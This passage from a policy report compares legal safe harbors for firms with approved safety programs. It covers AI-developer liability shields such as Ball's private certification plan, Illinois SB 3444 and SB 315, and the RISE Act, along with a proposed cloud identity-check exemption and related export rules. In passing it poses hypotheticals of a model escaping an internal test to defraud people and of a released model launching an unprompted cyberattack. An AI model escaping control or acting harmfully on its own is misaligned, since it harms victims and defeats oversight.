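OSHA decides whether a workplace deserves relief before anyone gets hurt there, but under most of the rules in this section, that decision comes after the harm. The table shows who makes the decision and what victims lose if the defendant succeeds.

| Rule | Who judges the defendant's precautions | What victims lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing credit | A judge, after conviction | Nothing directly |
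| Justice Department policy | Prosecutors, after disclosure | Nothing directly, since the company must still compensate them |
| Proposed medical safe harbor | A court, after the injury | Compensation from a doctor who followed the guideline |
| Ohio's cybersecurity law | A court, after the breach | The tort claim |
| Connecticut's cybersecurity law | A court, after the breach | Punitive damages |
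| Health-data amendment | A regulator, usually after the breach | Nothing directly |

A full shield would protect a company from lawsuits once somebody approves its program, regardless of what a court might later learn about the program. A defense like Ohio's protects the company only if a court finds that the program qualifies. An example with invented numbers shows how differently the two can affect a company's choices.

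Each year a company has a 10% chance of an accident that would do $10 million of harm to other people. An extra precaution costing $300,000 would cut the chance to 5%. It would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, so it is worth taking. The company considers only the precaution's cost and its own liability. Under the defense, a court always protects a company that took the precaution, and if the company skipped it, the court notices with the probability shown.

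| Rule | Expected liability without the precaution | With it | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for all harm, victims always sue | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Liable for all harm, victims sue half the time | $500,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Full shield that doesn't require the precaution | $0 | $0 | No |
| Defense, victims sue half the time, court notices 80% of the time | $400,000 | $0 | Yes |
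| Defense, victims sue half the time, court notices 40% of the time | $200,000 | $0 | No |

When victims sue only half the time, a defense for companies that took a precaution can encourage more care than liability for all harm. Under ordinary liability, the precaution halves what the company expects to pay, whereas under the defense it reduces that amount to zero. But this works only if the court is good at detecting when the precaution was missing. If it does so only 40% of the time, the company is better off skipping the precaution.

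The defense also fails to encourage the precaution if the approved framework leaves it out, because a company that followed the framework would win in court without it, just as it would under a full shield. This is a bigger problem where dangers change quickly, because the framework can be out of date by the time an accident happens. Utah's exception for known threats partly solves this problem, since a company that has learned of a danger can't rely on a framework that overlooks it.

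Review after harm also has weaknesses. A judge who knows an accident happened may struggle to believe the program was good. Defending a program in court is also expensive, so a careful company may settle a case it would have won. Supporters of full shields want to spare companies this uncertainty. But advance approval is only as reliable as the check behind it, as EPA found when it visited Performance Track members it had admitted on paperwork alone.

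The threat of a later lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds a company's assets. A company with $100 million in assets can't pay for a $10 billion disaster, so it would lose no more from that disaster than from a $100 million one. About a third of the organizations that Grilli and colleagues studied couldn't pay their fines in full, even though the median fine was only $100,000. When a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, somebody has to check its precautions before an accident. A legislature could require that check and still let a court examine the program afterward, so that a company couldn't rely on an earlier approval if it had since abandoned the approved precautions.

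## Proposals to shield AI developers that adopt approved safety programs

Most proposals to shield AI developers from lawsuits have stalled. Illinois considered one of the broadest in 2026, but its legislature instead passed a law that requires annual safety audits and gives developers no protection from lawsuits. Texas has a narrower defense in force, which applies only when the state sues.

| Proposal | Who qualifies | Who checks the program | Relief | Status |
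|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball's plan | Developers that choose certification | Private bodies with a government license | No tort liability for misuse by others | A policy paper, not a bill |
| California SB 813 | Developers with certification | Private bodies that the attorney general designates | Help in defending injury and property claims | Legislature did not pass it in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of the largest models | Nobody in advance | No liability for very large harms | Stalled in May 2026 |
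| Federal RISE Act | Developers whose products professionals use | Nobody in advance | Immunity for errors in professional work | Congress had not passed it by its planned start, December 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | Developers and users of AI systems | A court, if the state sues | Defense against state penalties | In force since January 2026 |

### Private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a market of private regulators. A government commission would license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would write its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. The commission would periodically audit the private bodies.

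Developers would join voluntarily, and in return nobody could sue them in tort, the part of the law that covers injuries and property damage, over other people's misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write malware, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer would still be liable for harm it caused more directly, such as when a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people. Civil rights, consumer protection and other statutes would still apply.

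A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its private body found that it had broken the standards. The commission could also revoke the private body's license, which would end the protection of every developer the body had certified. Ball wants this threat to prevent a race to the bottom. If companies A and B both chose the most lenient body, and it lost its license after B's models caused a disaster, A would lose its protection too. A therefore has a reason to avoid that body from the start.

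Ball calls this a blunt instrument. If one body certified most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its license and expose them all to lawsuits at once. The plan also leaves open whether revocation would revive claims over earlier harm. If it didn't, the victims of the disaster that revealed the lax oversight would have no claim against company B unless they could show gross negligence or worse.

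Finding independent regulators would also be difficult. Ball expects some of the necessary experts to come from AI companies, in which they may have a financial stake. He suggests making these experts sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the private bodies' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. But developers would still choose their regulator and could switch to another.

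Ball also describes weaker versions of the shield. In one, it could cover only harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, certification would create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. In another, a legislature could offer only the presumption, for harms of any size. Ball thinks some developers would not join under that version.

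California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. Under the bill, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to grant certification, which would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. Legislators did not pass the bill that year.

### A shield for developers that publish a safety plan

SB 3444 would have required much less of developers. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. As introduced, it covers any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations or more than $100 million of computing. It protects these developers from liability for "critical harms", which are at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that the model caused or materially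 enabled. The harm must also have come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol and follow it until it releases the model. At release, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and what it did about the risks. The protocol must describe the developer's tests, its thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, its safeguards and its cybersecurity, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. For example, the protocol must state "whether and how" the developer will use outside experts, so a developer could comply by stating that it won't. The protocol must also describe how the developer will monitor a released model that it deploys itself, but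 the shield depends only on what the developer did before release.

A developer could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. If it already had a similar protocol, it could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or let a federal agency test its models. The federal option would at least give outsiders access to the models, but the developer wouldn't have to pass the tests.

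Under SB 3444, nobody would review a developer's protocol in advance. After a disaster, a court would presumably have to decide whether the developer had followed it. If so, the developer would lose its protection only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. A reckless developer knows about a serious danger and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent one overlooks a danger that a careful developer would have noticed. The bill would protect a developer whose negligence killed hundreds of people, as long as it had published and followed its protocol.

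Because the shield covers only the largest harms, a developer whose negligence caused $900 million in damage could owe all of it, while one whose negligence caused $1.1 billion could owe nothing. Ball's version with a threshold instead gives developers less protection against the largest claims.

The Illinois Senate did not vote on the bill by its deadline. The bill's official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), shows that it went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it.

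### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said in April 2026 that the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that transparency laws should ensure public safety and hold developers accountable, "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

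In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the testimony from a report by the newsletter Transformer. Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

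That distinction is hard to apply to SB 3444, which doesn't require any developer to publish a protocol or a report. Publication is only a condition for getting the shield, so without the shield the bill would have done almost nothing.

### Disclosure to professionals and state defenses

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, *S. 2081*, in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

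Before release, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards at least as rigorously as other companies do. It would also have to publish the model's specification and warn professionals about known failures. It could withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure, it would have 30 days to update these documents. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. It would also lose its immunity if it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct, and people could still sue it for fraud.

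These conditions mostly require disclosure, so a developer could qualify with an unreliable product by describing its faults accurately. The bill's findings justify this by citing professionals' existing duty to understand their tools. If a developer warns that its product often gets children's doses wrong, a doctor can check those doses, and a patient can sue a doctor who doesn't. But the immunity also covers undiscovered errors, which the doctor may have no way to catch. The patient might then be unable to recover anything from either the doctor or the developer.

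Lummis's RISE Act would override state claims against developers that qualify. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress had not passed it by December 1, 2025, when it was supposed to take effect.

Since January 1, 2026, Texas HB 149 has prohibited certain uses of AI, such as intentional discrimination. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognized AI risk framework, such as the one from NIST. Like EPA's Audit Policy, the defense rewards companies for finding their own violations. Victims lose little directly, because they can't sue under the law anyway. A 2024 Colorado law on high-risk AI systems included a similar defense, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

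### The case for a shield

Ball argues that developers probably already face tort liability for some harms, but nobody knows which. Very few tort cases reach trial, so developers have few rulings to learn from. A single bad ruling, he says, could set the American industry back by months or more while it competes with China. He points to the 1980s, when uncertainty over liability left vaccine makers, airplane manufacturers and day care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

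Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, also said it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must prevent their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility (Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). This makes it hard to say how much a shield would benefit developers, since they may have little liability to escape.

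Supporters also think specialists would set better standards than courts. Ball argues that without legislation, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the first standards of care, in whatever order cases arrive. Private bodies could hire experts, use AI to run their audits, and write separate standards for different kinds of developer. Competition among them would discourage needless rules. Developers would join for the shield, and perhaps also because certification would reassure corporate customers.

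Ball argues for limiting the shield to misuse mainly because AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks nobody could run a business that had to pay for everything people did with human-level intelligence. He notes that victims would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball expects anyone it harmed would have found Anthropic the easiest to sue.

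The comparison with telephones is limited because an AI model might help a caller plan the fraud, which a phone company doesn't do. A developer can also train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for suspicious use. Ball himself lists such precautions among the tasks that only the developer could take primary responsibility for. This is a reason to give developers a strong incentive to take them, but it doesn't settle whether lawsuits or audits would provide a better one.

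Finally, Ball argues that lawsuits are an inefficient way to compensate people. Victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. The federal program for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% of its money to them. But that program pays victims from a fund, and Ball's plan doesn't include one, so victims of misuse could recover money only from the person who misused the model.

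### The case against it

Most of the published criticism concerns SB 3444. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for "a very weak requirement", and called this "pretty indefensible". Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would make developers more liable. According to Miller, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, considered SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

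Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the requirement that victims prove intent or recklessness. She told Munis that the law usually makes companies pay for harm from highly dangerous activities, whatever their state of mind. Proving that a developer caused a disaster on purpose would be very difficult. Munis also notes that the bill had no way to enforce its safety plans.

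These criticisms apply less to Ball's plan, which requires annual audits and cancels protection for gross negligence. But both proposals would leave some victims of ordinary negligence with no claim against the developer. They would also weaken developers' incentive to take precautions that their protocol or private regulator doesn't require.

A shield would also conflict with the Trump administration's approach. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would make AI safer than new rules would. If the government relies on lawsuits instead of regulation, a broad shield would remove much of the remaining legal check on AI developers.

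### Proposals to make developers more liable

Some legislators and advocates want to make it easier for victims to win in court. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill called *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes, however careful they had been, as companies that use explosives already are.

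The model bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. This resembles SB 3444's definition of critical harm, but the two bills treat developers in opposite ways. Under the model bill, a developer couldn't escape liability by arguing that its model acted on its own. It would also be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after releasing a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify the model. Contracts that shift the developer's liability to its customers would be void.

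Ball and the Future of Life Institute both think negligence lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI development. Ball worries that courts lack the expertise to judge whether a developer was careful, so he wants specialists to do it. The institute worries that victims can't prove carelessness because the company holds the evidence, so it would hold developers strictly liable, however careful they were. Strict liability would give developers a reason to take useful precautions that no regulator had thought of. But it can't make a company pay more than it has, and Ball would object that developers can't control everything people do with their models, particularly if the weights are public.

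The table compares how each proposal would treat a developer that met all its conditions and was negligent but not reckless or grossly negligent. "Ordinary law" means that victims could sue as they can now, with uncertain prospects.

| Event | Ball's full shield | SB 3444 | RISE Act | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon that kills 150 people | Developer protected | Developer protected | Ordinary law | Developer pays |
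| The same weapon kills 50 people | Developer protected | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Ordinary law |
| A released model carries out a $2 billion cyberattack that nobody told it to | Probably ordinary law | Developer protected | Ordinary law | Developer pays |
| A doctor relies on a model's wrong dose and injures a patient | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Developer protected | Ordinary law |

Ball's plan probably wouldn't cover the cyberattack because nobody misused the model. SB 3444 would have covered it, so that bill gives developers more protection in cases where their own choices are most likely to be at fault.

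Several other proposals would increase liability for particular products or kinds of harm:

- Illinois HB 5044 would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for the harm they cause. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that wrote the model for the bill, called it a step toward "justice for people who have suffered severe harm".
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
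- Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. A third party might be a business whose systems were damaged by an agent that someone else was using.

Other drafts would require more care from developers. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI laws but let states give people greater protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would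 let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That bill would also override state AI laws, possibly including the new Illinois law.

### Illinois SB 315: audits without relief

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Anthropic had supported an earlier version, SB 3261, while OpenAI had backed SB 3444. By May both companies had endorsed SB 315, and OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

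The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, they must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or tell the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

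Each large developer must hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has complied. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. A developer can comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. SB 3444 would have accepted a federal testing agreement with no audit.

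Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. New York's original bill did, but legislators removed the requirement after the industry opposed it, according to Miller.

The audits have two important limits. They check whether companies meet "their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out, so a developer could pass with a weak plan. The developer also still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants did under the old system in Gujarat.

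Victims can't sue a developer just for violating SB 315, because only state officials can enforce it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The technology trade association NetChoice (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $3 million, which is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The law may have a larger effect through ordinary lawsuits, which it still allows. If an audit found that a developer had ignored its own safety plan, people harmed by its model could use that finding as evidence of negligence.

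NetChoice opposed SB 315 because frontier AI audits have no recognized standards, established methods or certified auditors. The same problem would affect Ball's plan, although his private bodies would be responsible for developing the standards. Unreliable audits would do more damage under his plan because passing one would protect a developer from lawsuits, while victims could still sue under SB 315.

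## The proposed exemption for cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, with an exemption for companies that run an approved program to deter abuse. The department hasn't finalized the rule, so there is no evidence yet of what the exemption would do. The closest precedent is a program under which US customs examines less of the cargo of vetted traders. Fifteen years after it began, auditors found its data too unreliable to show whether members were getting this benefit. The cloud exemption would be harder to evaluate, because customers do the harm and a provider that detects less abuse appears to have less of it.

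### What cloud companies would have to do

The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which means rented computing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers to steal data or spy, then switch to new servers before investigators can trace them. Some rent through foreign resellers, which may not record who their customers are.

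Each provider would have to run a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity. It would do the same for anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it, and would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last active. Foreign resellers would need similar programs.

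Providers would also have to report certain AI training runs. If a provider knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to tell the department. The provider would have to identify the customer, estimate the computing used, and describe how the customer protected the model from theft. The department planned to publish the technical threshold separately.

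Donald Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and Joe Biden ordered the training reports in October 2023. In January 2025, Trump rescinded the order for training reports but left the order for identity checks in place, as Kelly and Saade (2025) note in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a Georgetown University database, still lists the whole rule as proposed.

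### How a provider would earn the exemption

Under section 7.306 of the proposal, a provider could skip the identity checks if it had an approved Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The program would need reasonable procedures to:

- list the "red flags" that suggest malicious activity, such as doubtful identity documents, unusual account behavior or a warning from a victim
- detect those red flags, if feasible by pooling data with other providers in ways that protect privacy
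- respond to them, for example by monitoring or closing the account or by telling the police
- keep up with changes in attackers' methods
- train staff, supervise resellers, and involve the board or a senior manager, who must approve the first version

These requirements leave providers a lot of discretion. One permitted response to a red flag is to decide that no response is warranted.

The secretary of commerce would approve the program after consulting the defense and homeland security secretaries, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would consider whether the program suited the provider's size and products, whether it was "sufficiently robust", and how well the provider supervised its resellers. Helping police investigations and joining an industry consortium on abuse would also count in the provider's favor.

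The provider would apply in writing, and the secretary could ask for more information. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to visit the provider, test its program or commission an outside audit. EPA also relied on paperwork when it admitted Performance Track members, and it found many substandard systems when it later visited them.

| Duty | Ordinary provider | Exempt provider |
|---|---|---|
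| Verify foreign customers' identity | Yes | No |
| Report to the department every year | On its identity checks | On updates to its deterrence program |
| Undergo the department's compliance assessments | Yes | Probably not |
| Report foreign customers' large AI training runs | Yes | Yes |
| Face penalties for false statements | Yes | Yes |

The draft is inconsistent about whether approved providers are exempt from compliance assessments, in which the department can request an audit. One paragraph of section 7.306 exempts them, while another omits the assessments from its list of exemptions. Under the broader exemption, a provider would avoid the main outside check on its conduct by submitting a plan. The secretary could revoke the exemption at any time, but would need some way to learn that the program had failed.

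The department expected two officials to spend an average of ten hours each on every notification from a provider. Its estimated total cost of $409,200 for 500 notifications would pay for only four hours per official on each one. OSHA, by comparison, sends a team for several days to a workplace that applies to VPP.

The exemption could also weaken the training reports. An exempt provider must still report a foreign customer's training run, but it no longer has to verify which customers are foreign. A training run by a foreign company posing as an American one might go unreported. The rule's definition of "knowledge" limits this problem because it includes deliberately avoiding learning the facts.

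### Why the industry prefers monitoring

Kelly and Saade wrote their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Microsoft paid for part of the work, and most members of their working group came from cloud providers. Kelly and Saade argue that an identity check happens once, while the risk lasts as long as the account. Some companies and groups that commented on an earlier version of the plan thought skilled hackers would get around the checks. A hacker with a convincing stolen identity would pass the check at sign-up, but what he did with the server might later expose him.

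Providers also told a presidential advisory committee in 2023 that strict identity rules would be extremely burdensome and would annoy American allies by treating foreign customers differently from domestic ones.

The most interesting part of the industry's case is the consortium, which could detect abuse spread across several companies. A hacker might rent one server from each of five companies, and none would see enough to become suspicious. Identity checks at each company wouldn't reveal this unless the companies compared names. Kelly and Saade suggest federated learning, in which each company trains a shared detection model on its own records and shares only its changes to the model, not its customers' data.

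They also want a grace period for providers seeking the exemption, and due process before the department revokes an exemption. Due process would protect careful providers from arbitrary decisions, but it would also let a provider with a cosmetic compliance program keep its exemption longer.

The relief may be too small to change companies' behavior much. The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, at a total cost of $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, or an average of about $11,000 to $93,000 per company. Few companies would build a serious monitoring system to save that much, so the applicants would probably be those that already had one, as at Performance Track. But the estimate leaves out customers who would go elsewhere to avoid the checks, and for a large provider, losing them could matter much more than the paperwork.

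Some critics opposed the whole rule. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) accepts the goal but argues that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, thought the rule would harm users' privacy and ultimately national security.

### The case for keeping identity checks

Other commenters urged the department not to offer any exemptions, because they thought exemptions defeated the purpose of Trump's order. After an attack, identity records help investigators find out who rented the server. Even a false identity can help if the same name or payment card turns up elsewhere. A provider can close a suspicious account, but the hacker can open another the same day.

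Monitoring also has limits. Kelly and Saade acknowledge that a hacker's account may sit idle for long periods or behave like any other. Resellers usually can't see what their customers do on the servers, so a reseller would need help from the company that owns the servers to run a deterrence program.

Banks have to identify customers when they open an account and also watch for suspicious activity afterward. The department could ask the same of cloud companies. Exempting providers from identity checks makes sense only if the checks achieve very little, or if providers wouldn't monitor properly without that incentive.

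The Consumer Choice Center (2024), an advocacy group, also objected to the exemption. "Voluntary" help to the police counts toward approval, so the group feared that companies would hand over more customer data than the law requires. A provider could earn the exemption by cooperating generously with investigators even if it was bad at preventing abuse.

### When customers do the harm

An injured factory worker knows where the injury happened, and the employer usually does too. The victim of a cyberattack may be in another country, may not notice for months, and may never learn which cloud the attacker used. The provider also bears little of the loss, and earlier evidence suggested that internal controls work best against harms that cost the firm itself money. The provider has some reasons to prevent abuse, such as avoiding payments from stolen cards and protecting its reputation, but it also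 earns revenue from hackers who pay their bills.

Unlike factory hazards, attackers can also respond to stricter controls at one cloud by moving to another. Suppose 1,000 attackers are split equally between exempt and ordinary clouds, and the exempt clouds' new programs drive 200 of them to the ordinary ones. The exempt clouds now have 300 attackers and the ordinary ones have 700. A difference-in-differences study would show a reduction of 400 from the exemption, although all 1,000 attackers are still active.

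Even counting the hackers on one cloud is difficult, because the provider's count depends on how hard it looks. The numbers below are invented.

| Provider | Abusive accounts | Share it catches | Abusive accounts it knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exemption | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Afterward, with a good program | 150 | 60% | 90 |
| Afterward, with a cosmetic program | 300 | 10% | 30 |

The good program cuts abuse by a quarter, but the provider's figures get worse, more than doubling. Under the cosmetic program, the figures improve even though abuse rises by half. A regulator that relied on these figures would revoke the exemption for the good program.

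The department had no better figures. It conceded in the proposal that it couldn't calculate the number of attacks with certainty or put a precise value on the rule's benefits.

### Fewer examinations for trusted traders

US customs officials created the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Importers, carriers and other firms agree to secure their supply chains, and in return customs treats their cargo as less risky and examines it less often. Like a cloud provider, a C-TPAT member vouches for the conduct of other people, often abroad. A terrorist might hide a weapon in an importer's container at a foreign factory or port without the importer knowing.

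GAO reported in 2005 that customs was reducing scrutiny of importers in C-TPAT before checking that they had the security measures they described. Customs had checked only about a tenth of the program's certified members. In 2006 Congress wrote the program into law with three tiers for importers, so that those with verified security faced less scrutiny. But GAO found in 2008 that customs still had no measure of whether C-TPAT made supply chains more secure.

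In 2017 GAO tried to find out whether members got the promised relief. Its first analysis suggested that members' shipments did not consistently face fewer examinations or holds than other firms' shipments. Program officials then found errors in the data, and GAO concluded that the data were too unreliable to measure the benefits. Customs had probably been relying on them since 2012.

Customs should be able to count examinations easily, since it carries them out itself. Terrorist weapons in cargo are so rare that even perfect records might not show whether the program prevents them. Abuse of rented servers is far more common, so a cloud regulator would have enough cases to study. But a customs officer can open a container to inspect it, while a cloud customer's data may be encrypted.

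### Trusted data centers and the 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls have a similar scheme for data centers. In 2024 the Commerce Department began to offer "validated end user" status, which lets an approved data center abroad receive advanced American chips without a separate license for each shipment. A January 2025 rule revised the scheme and set baseline security duties that would begin a year later, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. But the department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so there is no useful record of the duties' results.

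Approval as a trusted data center is worth much more than the cloud exemption, because a data center needs new chips to stay competitive. The government can therefore threaten operators with a serious loss if they break their promises. The screening models described earlier suggest that such a valuable approval also gives careless operators more reason to fake a compliance program, unless someone checks the program well.

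Recent export rules have put more weight on customers' identities. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for certain chip exports. The company receiving the chips must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't import. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

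The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't stay under it by splitting a customer's work among buildings. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They must also identify their end users, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

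A deterrence program couldn't replace identity checks under the November rule. A hacker may reveal himself by attacking someone, but a Chinese company training a language model uses the chips much as a Japanese company would, so the provider has to know who owns the customer. Whether monitoring can replace identification therefore depends on whether the government wants to stop certain conduct or certain customers. The 2024 proposal tried to stop some of both, which may be why it kept the training reports for exempt providers.

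### What a regulator would have to measure

To know whether exempt clouds suffer less abuse, a regulator would first need to know what share of abuse each provider catches. It could open test accounts that imitate hackers' behavior without attacking anyone, and record how many the provider stopped and how quickly. The estimate of total abuse is then

abusive accounts = accounts the provider caught ÷ share of test accounts it caught

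If the provider in the earlier example caught 90 real accounts and 60% of the test accounts, it had about 150 abusive accounts in total. The tests would need to resemble real attacks, and providers mustn't be able to tell that they are tests. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, the tests would also give providers a reason to do the job properly.

A second estimate could come from attacks that victims, police and security firms trace back to the provider's cloud. If these outsiders find 50 abusive accounts and the provider had already caught 30 of them, that again suggests it catches 60% of abusive accounts. But careless hackers are easier for both the provider and outsiders to find, so this method tends to overstate how much the provider catches.

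Before granting any exemptions, the regulator would have to collect both kinds of data from the clouds that would become exempt and from ordinary ones, and adjust for each provider's size. It would also need to track abuse across the whole market, including foreign clouds and the hacked home routers that attackers use instead of rented servers. Kelly and Saade mention one network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices. If attackers only moved to foreign clouds or hacked devices, abuse at the exempt clouds would fall without making victims any safer.

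Four large providers dominate the market, which is too few for a convincing comparison between companies. But section 7.306 would also let the secretary exempt a single reseller or type of account. The department could approve qualified resellers in random order and compare those already exempt with those still waiting, while watching for hackers who moved from one group to the other.

Training runs would be easier to check than hacking. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and produces a large bill, so an auditor could compare a provider's billing records with the reports it filed. The main gap would be customers who split a run among several providers. An auditor could find them only by matching records across companies, which requires knowing who the customers are.

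## Applying the findings to AI labs

The evidence from factories is more useful for deciding how to check an AI lab's safety program than for deciding whether the lab should get relief. It suggests that a written program or an auditor chosen by the firm can hide poor practice, and there are early signs of both problems at labs. But nobody has measured whether any lab's program reduces harm, and there are so few frontier developers that comparing serious incidents inside and outside a safe harbor would probably miss even a large effect.

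### What labs have promised and done

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House about AI safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

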